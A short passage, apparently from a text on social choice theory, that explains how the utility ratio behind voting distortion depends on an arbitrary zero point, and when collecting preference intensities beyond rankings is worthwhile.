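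The size of the ratio depends on a further assumption about where zero is. If we add 1 to every utility in the election between A and B, the totals become 125.5 and 174.5. B is still better by 49, but the ratio falls from 2.9 to about 1.4. Preferences do not determine a zero point, even when they include preferences between lotteries.

Someone who denies that utilities are comparable does not think there is a total utility to lose, and distortion therefore cannot show them that rankings carry too little information. For those who accept some common scale, distortion shows when it is worth collecting more than rankings. A utilitarian who accepts the normalisation need not worry much about a vote of 90 to 10, but has good reason to ask how strongly people feel when the vote is 51 to 49.
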